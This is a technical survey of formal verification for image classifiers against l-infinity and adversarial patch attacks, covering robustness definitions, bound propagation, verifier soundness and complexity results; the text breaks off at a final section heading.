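# Formal verification of image classifiers against l-infinity and patch attacks

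## Stating the problem: the network, the attack and the images

Formally verifying a neural network means trying to prove mathematically that its output has some property for every input in a stated set. The idea comes from program verification, which means proving that a piece of code meets its specification. This is harder to do for image classifiers because nobody can write down a specification of what counts as a picture of a stop sign. In *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, Albarghouthi (2021) therefore calls it unrealistic to prove that a network does its whole task correctly, and turns to single properties that a good network should have. The most studied is robustness, which means that a small change to the input should not change the network's answer.

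Image classifiers often lack this property. Someone who knows a network's weights can compute a change to a picture that makes the network mislabel it, though a person would still label it correctly. Such attacks include l-infinity attacks, in which the attacker may change every pixel, but each only by a small amount, and patch attacks, in which the attacker may change only one small region, but usually to anything, as a sticker would. To prove a classifier safe against either attack, a researcher has to define exactly what the network computes, which altered images the attack allows, and what would count as a proof.

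### The classifier and its margin

An image enters the classifier as a list of numbers x, one per pixel for a grey image and three per pixel (red, green and blue) for a colour one. A feed-forward network passes this list through a chain of layers without ever looping back. Each hidden layer takes weighted sums of the numbers from the layer before, adds a constant to each sum, and then applies the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. With two hidden layers the whole computation is

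h₁ = max(0, W₁x + b₁)

h₂ = max(0, W₂h₁ + b₂)

f(x) = W₃h₂ + b₃

where the matrices W and the vectors b hold the values that training has fixed. Many image networks use convolutional layers, in which one small set of weights slides across the picture. These are still weighted sums, so nothing in the definitions changes. The output f(x) holds one score per class, and the label is the class with the highest score. Networks often convert the scores to probabilities at the end with a function called softmax, but softmax keeps the order of the scores, so a verifier can ignore it.

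Let a be the original image and k its correct class. The margin over a rival class j is the difference

mⱼ(x) = fₖ(x) − fⱼ(x).

The classifier is locally robust around a, for a set S of altered images, if mⱼ(x) > 0 for every x in S and every rival j. One image in S with a negative margin is enough to refute this; it is a counterexample, or simply an attack. (Conventions on ties differ. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, require a margin above zero, while Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, accept zero.)

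Because the guarantee is local, a proof around one photograph of a stop sign implies nothing about another photograph. Researchers therefore repeat the verification on many test images and report the certified accuracy, which is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust.

A network with two pixels and one hidden neuron illustrates the definitions. The neuron computes h = max(0, x₁ − x₂), class A always scores 0.6, and class B scores h. The image a = (0.5, 0.3) gives h = 0.2, so A wins by a margin of 0.4. If an attacker can change each pixel by up to 0.1, the worst choice is (0.6, 0.2), which gives h = 0.4 and a margin of 0.2, so the classifier is robust to this attack at a. In a one-pixel patch attack, the attacker can instead set one pixel to any value between 0 and 1. Setting the second pixel to 0, its worst value, still leaves a margin of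 0.1. Setting the first pixel to 1 raises h to 0.7 and lowers the margin to −0.1, so B wins.

With two pixels, anyone can find the worst case by eye. It is no longer obvious in a real network, where many neurons may be unstable, meaning that they can fall on either side of zero depending on what the attacker does.

### Three answers, and how far to trust them

A verifier is a program that takes a network, an input set and a property, and returns one of three answers: proved, attack found, or undecided. It returns "undecided" if it times out or finishes without settling the question. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the field's annual contest scores these answers. A correct proof or attack earns 10 points, an undecided case earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150 points. Such a large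 penalty makes sense, since people may rely on a false proof.

A verifier is sound if it never returns "proved" when an attack exists. Soundness alone does not make a verifier useful, since a program that always returns "undecided" is sound. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always finds either a proof or an attack.

Complete methods typically translate the network into a system of constraints, ReLU by ReLU, and let a solver search it exactly. Nakagawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Verification against Adversarial Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation*, consider the cost of this generally unaffordable in practice. Incomplete methods solve an easier problem by replacing the true constraints with looser ones, a step called relaxation. If the margin stays positive under the looser constraints, it stays positive under the true ones, so the proof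 is sound. If it does not, nothing follows, because the bad point may exist only in the relaxed problem. An incomplete method becomes complete when one adds branch and bound, as Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*, point out: split the undecided problem into cases, bound each, and split again where needed. Even so, completeness is a promise about unlimited time. In the contest's traffic-sign problems each case gets at most 480 seconds, after which a complete verifier answers "undecided" like any other. (Björklund and colleagues also work with a finer kind of answer, an estimate of how much of the input set is safe.)

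A failed attack does not prove that a network is robust. The usual attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts from an image in the allowed set and computes which direction of change in each pixel most lowers the correct class's score. It takes a small step that way, moves the result back into the allowed set if necessary, and repeats. It can get stuck or stop too early, and so miss an image that fools the network. *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches* (Rao, Stutz and Schiele, 2020) reports patch attacks on a hardened network using CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. The same network's error was 16.4% with 10 steps per attack and 57.2% with 1,000.

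Chiang and colleagues did something similar to two published patch defences, both of which clean up the image before it reaches the network. Against 42 by 42 pixel patches on ImageNet photographs, a network with the first defence, Local Gradient Smoothing, kept 78% accuracy when the attack did not account for the clean-up step, but only 14% when it did. With the second defence, Digital Watermarking, accuracy fell from 56% to 13%. Accuracy fell this far even though the attacker could place patches only in the corners.

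Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and certified accuracy is a lower bound. The gap between the two can be wide.

The lower bound holds only if the verifier is sound, and programs have bugs. An attack is easy to check by running the network on the image and looking at the label, as the competition's organisers do when tools disagree. A proof has no such quick test, so if one tool reports "proved" and no other tool finds an attack, the claim may stand. In the 2023 contest, a verifier called Marabou reported proofs for every case in one benchmark, which were later traced to faulty use of an external solver.

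Zhou and colleagues built a test to catch verifiers that claim false proofs. They trained 26 networks to mislabel certain chosen images while correctly labeling the inputs an attack program tried. They discarded every planted counterexample that a stronger attack could find and kept 206. Any verifier that answers "proved" on one of these cases is wrong. The test exposed bugs in Marabou, NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN, which later won the 2026 contest.

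A proof normally concerns exact real numbers, while a deployed network rounds after each operation. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks whose behaviour changes with the order and precision of the rounding, and every verifier they tested gave wrong results on them. An honestly trained network is unlikely to behave this way, but the result shows that a claim of soundness needs to specify which version of the network it covers.

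### The digits and the traffic signs

MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, is the standard small test for verifiers. *The MNIST Database* (LeCun, Cortes and Burges) contains 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, with every digit scaled to a common size and centred. Each image has 28 by 28 greyscale pixels, so the network receives 784 numbers, normally scaled from 0 (black) to 1 (white). There are ten classes, so a proof must show that none of the other nine can outscore the correct one.

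GTSRB, the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, is closer to an application. It has 43 classes of road sign, with 39,209 training images and 12,630 test images, according to *Robustness testing of AI systems* (2021). The images vary in perspective, shade, faded colour and lighting. Their sizes range from about 15 × 15 to 250 × 250 pixels, so researchers resize them before training. A common choice is 32 × 32 in colour with values scaled to [0, 1], as in *DARTS* (2018). This gives 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 inputs, roughly four times as many as for MNIST.

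The networks in the competition's traffic-sign benchmark take images of other sizes (30, 48 or 64 pixels a side), and *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) includes a classifier for 128 by 128 images. Resolution affects what a claim about a patch of a given pixel size means, because a 6 by 6 patch covers 3.5% of a 32 by 32 image but only 0.2% of a 128 by 128 one. A sticker that fills 6 by 6 pixels in the smaller image would fill 24 by 24 in the larger.

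### Every pixel, by a little

The l-infinity norm of a difference between two images is the largest change in any single value. The attack set is the l-infinity ball of radius ε (epsilon) around the original image, cut off at the limits of valid pixel values:

B(a, ε) = { x : |xᵢ − aᵢ| ≤ ε and 0 ≤ xᵢ ≤ 1, for every i }

This ball is a box with one dimension for each input. In Albarghouthi's worked example, each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST digit may change by at most 0.1. He describes this as a change of brightness, and the box does include uniformly brighter and darker digits, but it also includes images in which the attacker brightens one pixel and darkens its neighbour, in whatever pattern does the most damage.

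Researchers usually choose an ε too small to change what a person would call the image, since no theory determines the right value. MNIST digits are nearly pure black and white, so they stay easy to read after a shift of 0.1, and researchers often use larger values. Colour photographs have fainter contrasts, so the usual values are smaller, such as 8/255.

The fraction 8/255 arises because computers store pixel values as whole levels from 0 to 255, which are divided by 255 to scale them to [0, 1]. So 8/255 means eight levels, or about 0.031, and the 0.1 on MNIST is about 25 levels. Ladner and colleagues describe one benchmark, on CIFAR-10, with ε = 1/255, and the traffic-sign benchmark with ε of 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15. The traffic-sign values count whole levels, so on the [0, 1] scale they run from 0.004 to 0.059. If ε = 1 referred to pixels in [0, 1] instead, the attacker could submit any image.

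Preprocessing can cause the same problem. Many networks subtract an average from each pixel and divide by a standard deviation, which for MNIST is about 0.31. A radius of 0.1 on the original pixels then becomes about 0.32 on the first layer's inputs. Two results with the same stated ε can therefore allow perturbations that differ threefold in size, if ε is measured before this step in one and after it in the other.

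### One region, almost anything

The l-infinity attacker needs control of every pixel the camera delivers. In a physical setting, this would mean altering everything in view or, as Nakagawa and colleagues remark, breaking into the system itself. Someone with a sticker or a can of paint can change only part of one object, but has no reason to make the change subtle. Björklund and colleagues motivate the patch model with two pictures, one of graffiti on a traffic sign and one of a sunbeam falling across part of an image, which can happen without an attacker. They model both as a rectangle of pixels that can take any colours.

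To write this as an input set, let P be a mask, an array of the same shape as the image with 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) defines the altered images as

x = (1 − P) ⊙ a + P ⊙ q

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, q is any valid image, and P ranges over all permitted placements. Outside the mask the original pixels survive untouched; inside it, q replaces them. For one fixed mask the set is again a box: each pixel in the patch runs over all of [0, 1], and every other pixel has no freedom. The full attack set is the union of these boxes. The classifier is robust only if it is robust on each one, which is what went wrong in the two-pixel example.

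The top-left corner of a w by w patch on an n by n image can sit in n − w + 1 rows and the same number of columns, so there are (n − w + 1)² boxes.

| Image | Patch | Positions | Free values per position | Share of image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 28 × 28 grey | 2 × 2 | 729 | 4 | 0.5% |
| GTSRB, 32 × 32 colour | 3 × 3 | 900 | 27 | 0.9% |
| GTSRB, 32 × 32 colour | 6 × 6 | 729 | 108 | 3.5% |
| GTSRB, 32 × 32 colour | 8 × 8 | 625 | 192 | 6.25% |

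The 2 by 2 patch on MNIST and the 6 by 6 patch on a traffic sign each have 27 × 27 = 729 possible positions, since 28 − 2 + 1 and 32 − 6 + 1 are both 27, but only the MNIST patch could be checked by trying every image. With 256 grey levels, its four free pixels allow about 4.3 billion patterns per position, or some 3 trillion images over all positions, and a large computer could try them all. The 108 free values of the traffic-sign patch allow about 10²⁶⁰ patterns at a single position.

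"Robust to patches" can mean several things, and the most important difference is which patch positions are covered. Rao and colleagues trained a GTSRB network against 8 by 8 patches at one fixed position. Its error was 3.0% when attacked at that position, 85.6% with patches at random positions, and 93.9% when the attack also searched for the best position. Chiang and colleagues prove robustness for every position. Björklund and colleagues analyse each patch at one randomly chosen position, which is legitimate to measure but covers only one of about 729 boxes.

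A proof for all positions of a 6 by 6 square also covers every smaller patch that fits inside the square, whatever its shape, because the attacker may leave any of the pixels unchanged. For the same reason, it covers the unaltered image. It does not cover a strip one pixel wide and ten long, which is a shape a sunbeam might well make.

Most work on patch attacks lets the attacker set the pixels in the patch to any valid value. Nakagawa and colleagues instead limit the Euclidean length of the change over each 2 by 2 cell of pixels, with a limit between 0.02 and 0.30 in their main experiments. An attacker under that limit cannot turn even one pixel from black to white, so the model fits a faint smudge better than a sticker. The cells also form a fixed grid without overlaps. A 28 by 28 digit has 196 such cells, but a 2 by 2 patch could go in 729 places, and a patch that straddles two cells falls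 outside the attack when only one cell may change. They acknowledge that a fixed grid may fit real patches poorly.

Their model extends easily to several regions if the attacker can choose k cells. When patches can be placed freely, the number of possible placements grows quickly with the number of patches. Two 2 by 2 patches on an MNIST digit can take 265,356 pairs of different positions.

### What both sets leave out

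Neither set of images contains the other, so a classifier can be robust to one attack but not the other. A patch can turn a black pixel white, which the l-infinity ball excludes for any ordinary ε, and an l-infinity attack can change pixels outside the patch.

Many of the changes that affect images of real signs fall outside both the l-infinity and patch sets. *Robustness testing of AI systems* lists rotated, covered and damaged signs, changing light, and cameras that are dirty or worn from long use. A slight rotation moves the edge of a sign by a pixel or two, which can change many pixel values by far more than 8/255 and across far more than one small region. Even a sticker is only roughly a patch, because the patch set allows no change outside the mask, while the angle and light change across the whole image as a car approaches the sign. An attacker may also reprint the whole sign. *Fooling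 a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* starts from high-resolution printing templates for speed signs.

Researchers can define sets for some of these changes too. One benchmark in the competition tests whether a classifier keeps its label when the camera moves. The permitted movements are on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre, so a proof covers far less movement than a camera on a moving car undergoes.

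Another weakness of the patch model is that a patch can hide the information needed to determine the correct label. A change of 8/255 never turns a "30" sign into an "80" sign, but a patch that covers the first digit may leave no way to tell which it was, so a classifier required to give the original label would have to guess. Rao and colleagues therefore keep their 8 by 8 patches off the central 10 by 10 pixels of the image, where they assume the essential features lie. By the counting rule above, that leaves 336 of the 625 positions. A verifier that has to cover all 625 will encounter some images that no classifier or person could be expected to label correctly.

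## Why high-dimensional attacks defeat verifiers

If a classifier had no ReLUs, finding the worst image in a box would be easy. Each margin would be a weighted sum of pixels, and the attacker would move every pixel to whichever end of its range lowers the sum. For an MNIST digit, that means 784 independent choices. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) states more generally that with weighted sums alone, verification reduces to linear programming, a standard kind of optimisation that computers do quickly even with many variables.

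With ReLUs, the effect of changing one pixel can depend on the values of the others. For example, brightening a pixel may lower the margin when a certain neuron is on and make no difference when it is off, and whether the neuron is on depends on the other 783 pixels. The more pixels an attacker controls, the more of these interactions a verifier has to account for.

### Cutting the box into smaller boxes

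Interval arithmetic is the sound method that needs the least computation. It computes lower and upper bounds for each neuron from the bounds of the previous layer. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) introduces ReluVal, a verifier built on interval arithmetic, and shows the weakness of interval arithmetic on a tiny network. The inputs are x, between 4 and 6, and y, between 1 and 5. Two hidden neurons compute 2x + 3y and x + y, and the output is the first minus the second. Both neurons are always positive, so the ReLUs change nothing and the output is x + 2y, which lies between 6 and 16.

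Interval arithmetic gives a wider range. The first neuron ranges from 11 to 27 and the second from 5 to 11, so the computed output range is 11 − 11 = 0 to 27 − 5 = 22. But an output of 22 would require x = 6 and y = 5 in the first neuron and x = 4 and y = 1 in the second. Interval arithmetic does not account for both neurons receiving the same inputs, which Wang and colleagues call the dependency problem.

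One remedy is to split the box into smaller ones, because the error shrinks with the input ranges. Splitting y at 3 and bounding each half separately gives a combined range of 2 to 20. Splitting x as well makes four boxes and narrows the combined range to 3 to 19. The true range is 10 wide, so halving both input ranges has halved the excess from 12 to 6, but it required four boxes for two inputs.

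Splitting the range of each of n inputs in half produces 2ⁿ boxes and only halves the error in the bounds. An l-infinity ball around an MNIST digit has 784 inputs, which gives 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes, or about 10²³⁶. A 6 by 6 colour patch at a single position has 108 inputs, which gives 2¹⁰⁸ boxes, or about 3 × 10³². A computer that bounded a billion boxes per second would take about 10¹⁶ years to process the boxes for the patch.

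Real programs choose which input to split. ReluVal, for example, estimates which input affects the output most and splits that input's range first. This works well on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft whose networks have five inputs, so halving every range gives only 32 boxes. ReluVal was on average 200 times faster than the solver introduced in *Reluplex* (2017), and within 4 hours it proved one property that the older solver had not settled after 5 days.

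In an image, influence on the output is usually spread over many pixels. If all 784 pixels of an MNIST image contribute equally, halving the range of one removes only 1/1,568 of the total width. Halving the ranges of ten produces 1,024 boxes and removes less than 1%. On MNIST, Wang and colleagues proved robustness for 39.4% of 5,000 random test images, with a maximum change of 5 per pixel (presumably 5 grey levels out of 255, or about 0.02 on the [0, 1] scale). The same difficulty appears with patches on traffic signs. Björklund and colleagues gave two tools 10 minutes per case. The tool that splits inputs finished only 4–5% of the harder cases, while the one that splits on neurons finished 68–79%.

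### Small changes that add up

A neuron in the first layer computes z = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b before its ReLU. If the attacker can change each pixel by up to ε, pixel i can move z by up to ε|wᵢ| in either direction. Nothing stops the attacker from choosing every pixel so that all these contributions push the same way, so the range of z has width

2ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

If a neuron has 784 weights, each either +1/28 or −1/28, their absolute values sum to 28. With ε = 0.1, an attacker can therefore move z by 0.1 × 28 = 2.8 in either direction. If each pixel instead changes by a random amount between −0.1 and 0.1, the contributions mostly cancel, and z typically moves by about 0.06. The worst case is almost 50 times larger, so a network that handles noisy images well may still be hard to prove robust.

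(The cut-off at black and white helps a little. Most pixels of an MNIST digit are exactly 0 and can only get brighter, which removes up to half of the 5.6.)

This gap widens with resolution. If the weights shrink as their number grows, so that their squares still sum to 1, the effect of random noise stays the same but the worst case grows with the square root of the number of inputs. At ε = 8/255, the range of z is about 3.5 wide for a 32 by 32 colour image and 13.9 for a 128 by 128 one, while random noise typically moves z by about 0.02 in both.

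These ranges are exact for any one neuron, because some image in the ball reaches each end. The dependency problem returns on a larger scale in the second layer. If two first-layer neurons have weights with unrelated signs, an attacker who pushes the first up by 2.8 moves the second by only about 0.1, because roughly half the pixels push the second down. Interval arithmetic still allows both to rise by 2.8 at once.

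If a second-layer neuron sums 100 such neurons, all of them on, interval arithmetic allows the total to rise by 280. The true maximum is about 22, so the bound is more than ten times too loose, even though the ReLUs have not yet introduced any error. More careful methods avoid this looseness by describing each neuron as a linear function of the pixels, but that description is exact only while each ReLU's input stays on one side of zero.

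### A patch frees few pixels, but frees them completely

A 5 by 5 patch of arbitrary content on a grey image lets 25 pixels take any value from 0 to 1. The neuron with weights of size 1/28 then has a range of width 25/28, or about 0.9, which is less than a sixth of the width under the l-infinity attack. If each first-layer neuron takes the whole image as input with fairly even weights, a patch at a known position produces narrower ranges in that layer than the l-infinity attack does.

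In convolutional layers, the comparison reverses, and a patch attack can give a neuron a wider range than an l-infinity attack. Each neuron takes input from only a small window, say 3 by 3 pixels, through a filter of nine weights. If each weight has size 1/3, the l-infinity attack with ε = 0.1 gives the neuron a range 0.6 wide. If the window lies inside the patch, the range is 3 wide, which covers every value the neuron could take on any image, so the original image doesn't help the verifier narrow it.

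On a 28 by 28 image, a 3 by 3 filter has 26 × 26 = 676 positions. A 5 by 5 patch away from the edge touches 49 of them and completely covers 9. The patch therefore disturbs a few neurons in the layer as much as possible and leaves the rest unchanged, while the l-infinity attack disturbs every neuron moderately.

A patch affects a larger share of the network's activations as its influence spreads through the layers. The convolutional network in Björklund and colleagues' traffic-sign experiment applies 32 filters at 30 × 30 positions, which makes 28,800 activations in the first layer. A 6 by 6 patch away from the edge affects 2,048 of these, about 7%. The network then averages neighbouring values and applies filters with 4 by 4 windows, so the patch can influence up to 64 of the 144 positions in the second convolutional layer. If the patch is near the centre, it can influence every position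 in the third, even though it covers only 3.5% of the image. A verifier has to deal with this separately for each of the 729 places where the patch could go, unless it can analyse them together.

### Unstable neurons

A ReLU whose input range is entirely above zero outputs its input unchanged, and one whose range is entirely below zero always outputs zero. Both behave linearly, so a verifier can treat them exactly. Unstable neurons, whose ranges straddle zero, make verification harder because they are not linear, and wide ranges produce more of them. The l-infinity attack makes the example neuron unstable whenever the original image puts z within 2.8 of zero.

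A verifier can handle an unstable neuron by considering both cases, on and off. Once it has fixed the state of every unstable neuron, the network is linear, and linear programming can determine whether an attack can succeed. With k unstable neurons there are up to 2ᵏ combinations. If k is 20, that means about a million linear programs, which is feasible even for an image with thousands of pixels. If all 28,800 activations in the traffic-sign network's first layer were unstable, there would be about 10⁸⁶⁷⁰ combinations.

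This is an upper limit, because many combinations may never occur. How many do occur depends on the number of inputs. With two inputs, each first-layer neuron switches on or off along a straight line in the plane. A hundred lines divide the plane into at most 5,051 regions, so almost none of the 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) combinations can occur. With 100 or more inputs, all of them can, and a single colour patch has 108 free values. For deeper networks, *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) gives an upper bound on the number of regions that grows exponentially with the number of inputs, d. The bound is on the order of n^((ℓ−1)d), where ℓ is the number of layers and n is the largest number of neurons in a hidden layer.

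The alternative is to leave the neurons unsplit and approximate each unstable one more loosely. If a neuron's input runs from −2.8 to 2.8, the lowest straight line that stays above the ReLU equals 1.4 at zero, where the true output is 0. If the input runs from −0.06 to 0.06, the gap is only 0.03. Each error widens the ranges in the next layer, which makes more neurons there unstable and adds more errors. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, describe how these errors compound from layer to layer, often until the final bounds are too loose to decide anything.

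Splitting a neuron removes its error but can double the number of cases the verifier has to check. The number of weights in a network is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Björklund and colleagues' convolutional network has fewer weights than the fully connected one they compare it with, but it has 33,664 ReLUs to the other's 900, and their tool takes longer to verify it.

Moving a patch changes which neurons are unstable, which further complicates verification. Das and colleagues studied whether a verifier can save work by proving one general statement about an intermediate layer and reusing it for many related cases, such as the 729 positions of a 2 by 2 patch on a digit. The statement has to allow for every neuron that is unstable in any of the cases it covers, and if there are too many, the verifier can no longer prove it. The researchers mainly measured attacks on scattered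 pixels, but found similar trends for patches. In the first layer, few neurons stayed stable across nearly all cases, and reuse rarely worked. It worked better in later layers, especially in networks trained with verification in mind. The researchers then built a tool that chooses where to reuse proofs, which was on average 1.13 times as fast as the earlier reuse method.

### What NP-completeness does and does not imply

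Complexity theory gives a partial answer to whether a better algorithm could avoid these difficulties. Deciding whether any input in a given box makes a ReLU network's output meet a given condition is NP-complete. For a robustness check, the condition is that a rival class scores at least as high as the correct one. NP-completeness means that a computer can check a "yes" answer quickly if given the right evidence, and that an algorithm that always solved the problem quickly would make it possible to solve every other problem with this property quickly too. These include many problems that people have tried to solve quickly for decades without success.

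*Reluplex* included a proof of this, but Sälzer and Lange (2022) found and repaired gaps in it in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*. The original proof used the attacking input as evidence without showing that it can always be written in a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead use the on or off state of each ReLU, given which linear programming finds a suitable input if there is one.

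To show that the problem is hard, one builds networks that encode logic puzzles. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, gives an especially clean construction. It starts from a formula made of m clauses, each with three terms, such as "X₁ or not X₂ or X₃". Deciding whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause is a classic NP-complete problem. The network has one input per variable, running from 0 for false to 1 for true, and four ReLUs per clause:

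- Three of the ReLUs handle one term each. They compute max(0, t − 1/2), where t is x for a plain variable and 1 − x for a negated one. The output adds these with weight 2/3, so each true term contributes 1/3.
- The fourth computes max(0, s − 1/3), where s is the average of the three values of t. The output subtracts it, which cancels anything the clause has contributed beyond 1/3.

A clause therefore adds 1/3 to the output if at least one of its terms is true, and nothing otherwise. Soltanalian proves that inputs strictly between 0 and 1 never give a higher output than can be reached by rounding each of them to 0 or 1. The output can reach m/3 only if the formula has a solution, so a program that could always decide quickly whether the output can reach m/3 would also solve the logic problem.

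Sälzer and Lange show that the problem stays hard with one hidden layer and a single output, and also when the weights and biases take just three values (one negative, zero and one positive). Froese and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard even with one input, if the number of layers can grow. For a fixed number of layers, they show that going through the network's linear regions one at a time is essentially the best any algorithm can do in the worst case. This last result depends on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption that logic problems like the one above take exponential time.

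If NP-complete problems have no fast algorithm, as is commonly believed, then no verifier can be sound, complete and fast on every network. A network trained to read digits or traffic signs is not necessarily hard to verify, however, since nobody trains such a network to encode logic puzzles. Deciding whether a logical formula can be satisfied is also NP-complete, yet solvers routinely handle very large formulas from industry. The theorem also doesn't limit the speed of incomplete methods. Interval arithmetic takes about as long as running the network a few times, however many pixels the attacker controls, but it may return "undecided".

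Sälzer and Lange also point out that the problem becomes solvable in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed bound. In practice, only the unstable ReLUs count, because a verifier can replace a stable one with a linear function. So the theorem does not rule out choosing or training a network that has few unstable ReLUs on the images of interest.

Soltanalian shows that the hard networks stay hard to verify when a little random noise is added, so their difficulty does not depend on weights being exactly 1/3 or 2/3. In some other areas of optimisation, such noise does make hard cases easy. The proof uses formulas that either have a solution or leave at least a tenth of their clauses false under every assignment. The highest network outputs in the two cases differ by at least m/30, a gap that grows with the size of the formula. Random noise with a standard deviation of about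 0.0005 on every weight and bias therefore changes the answer with probability at most e^(−m/8). Under a slightly stronger assumption than before, no exact verifier can have a polynomial average running time on every network perturbed in this way. These networks were built to be hard before the noise was added, and Soltanalian makes no claim about typical trained networks.

Theory thus cannot tell a user whether a particular traffic-sign classifier is within reach. For that, someone has to run a verifier on it.

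### A failed attempt on traffic signs

Shua, David and Sharif (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Through Artifact Design*, tried to verify an unusual defence. They proposed redesigning traffic signs with new symbols and colours so that a classifier could tell them apart more reliably under attack. They generated synthetic photographs of seven kinds of sign and trained several standard networks on attacked versions of them. They tested the defence against both patch and l-infinity attacks, but attempted verification only for the l-infinity attack, with ε = 8/255.

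On the redesigned signs, AutoAttack, a strong collection of attacks, left two convolutional networks with similar accuracy: 74.43% for a ResNet and 73.88% for a VGG. Shua and colleagues then ran α,β-CROWN on images for which AutoAttack had found no successful change, hoping to prove for some of them that no such change existed.

The verifier ran out of memory on the VGG network, even on a graphics processor with 80 GB. On the ResNet, it ran for up to 10 minutes per image without proving any image robust or finding any attacks. Changing its settings made no difference. It could not run on the third network, a MobileNet, because it did not support some of that network's layers.

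The number of activations probably explains the memory failure. For each neuron in a layer, verifiers of this kind may have to store one coefficient for every neuron in an earlier layer. The first layers of a VGG network typically apply 64 filters at every pixel, so a 32 by 32 image produces 65,536 activations per layer. Relating two such layers takes about 4.3 billion coefficients, or 17 GB, unless the program avoids storing the many that are zero.

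For the ResNet, the tests showed only that robust accuracy was between 0% and 74.43%. Shua and colleagues are somewhat reassured that α,β-CROWN found no attacks either, but this is weak evidence because the search ran out of time. They concluded that the tools might not yet be mature enough for networks and images like theirs. Their 2024 result concerns standard architectures that they trained to resist attacks but did not design to be easy to verify.

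## Proving robustness when every pixel may change

α,β-CROWN, the verifier that made no headway on the redesigned traffic signs, has proved robustness for other image classifiers, including one with 138 million weights. Like most current verifiers, it goes through a series of increasingly expensive steps. It starts by searching for an attack. If it finds none, it computes a quick upper bound on how far each rival class can get ahead. If that bound is too loose to give a proof, the program tightens it, and if this is still not enough, it splits the problem into cases by fixing unstable neurons on or off.

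A network with two inputs is enough to show what each step contributes. Both inputs range from −1 to 1, which stands for an l-infinity ball after shifting and scaling. The correct class always scores 2.5, and its only rival scores

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

We call the two hidden neurons the sum neuron and the difference neuron, after what they compute. The classifier is robust if y stays below 2.5. When both neurons are on, y is 2x₁, and when only one is on, y is that neuron's input. Both values are at most 2, so the true maximum of y is 2 and the classifier is robust. To prove this, a verifier has to bring its upper bound on y below 2.5.

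The program searches for an attack first because one adversarial image is enough to disprove robustness. Here, projected gradient descent raises x₁ to 1 and reaches y = 2, for example at (1, 0). The margin there is still 0.5, so the program has found no attack and next looks for a proof.

One entry in the 2026 contest gives an idea of how far the cheap steps go. SuperSimple, which its developer kept deliberately minimal, runs projected gradient descent and then computes linear bounds, and never splits a neuron. According to Ladner and colleagues, it found 1,007 attacks, while the winner, α,β-CROWN, found 1,182. The gap in proofs was much wider, at 544 against 1,982. (These counts cover the contest's whole main track, which includes many problems that do not involve images.)

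### Intervals and straight lines

Interval arithmetic puts each neuron's input between −2 and 2, its output between 0 and 2, and y at no more than 4. But y could reach 4 only if x₂ were 1 in the sum neuron and −1 in the difference neuron at the same time. This is the dependency problem again, and it leaves the bound well above 2.5.

Linear bound propagation removes part of this error by keeping each neuron's output tied to the inputs. Suppose a neuron's input z can run from l to u, with l negative and u positive. Its output then lies between two straight lines:

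αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α from 0 to 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. Both neurons in the example have l = −2 and u = 2, so the upper line is z/2 + 1. Putting it in place of each ReLU gives

y ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

The x₂ terms cancel, which they could not do in interval arithmetic. The remaining error comes from bounding the ReLU with lines. At z = 0, for example, the upper line gives 1 where the ReLU gives 0.

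In a deeper network, the program starts from the margin and works backward. It replaces the last layer's ReLUs with lines, substitutes in the weighted sums that feed them, and repeats this until it has a linear function of the pixels, for which the worst image is easy to find. The best-known method of this kind is CROWN, from 2018.

The upper line depends on l and u, so the program must compute a range for every neuron before it can bound the margin. In the first hidden layer, the ranges follow directly from the weights. Every later neuron needs its own backward passes. The convolutional traffic-sign network of Björklund and colleagues has 4,864 ReLUs beyond its first layer, so a full CROWN analysis of one image takes thousands of backward passes, whereas interval analysis takes a couple of forward passes. A graphics processor can run many of the backward passes at once.

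The slope α of the lower line matters whenever a ReLU counts against the rival class, because the verifier then needs a lower bound on the ReLU's output. Suppose the rival scored −y instead of y. With α = 1 for both neurons, the lower lines add up to 2x₁, which guarantees only that y is at least −2. Setting α = 1/2 raises this bound to −1, and α = 0 raises it to 0, the true minimum. CROWN sets each neuron's slope to 0 or 1 by a fixed rule based on that neuron's range. The optimised version, α-CROWN, adjusts all the slopes by gradient ascent to raise the guaranteed lower bound on the margin. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the optimisation can stop at any point without risking a false proof.

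Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* that α-CROWN's lines are the best possible if all one knows about a layer is a separate range for each neuron. α-CROWN loses precision only by assuming that every combination of values within those ranges can occur. In the example, both neuron inputs range from −2 to 2, so the assumed combinations form a square. The pairs that can occur fill a diamond with half that area, which excludes the corner (2, 2), where both neurons would be fully on.

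### The limit of treating neurons one at a time

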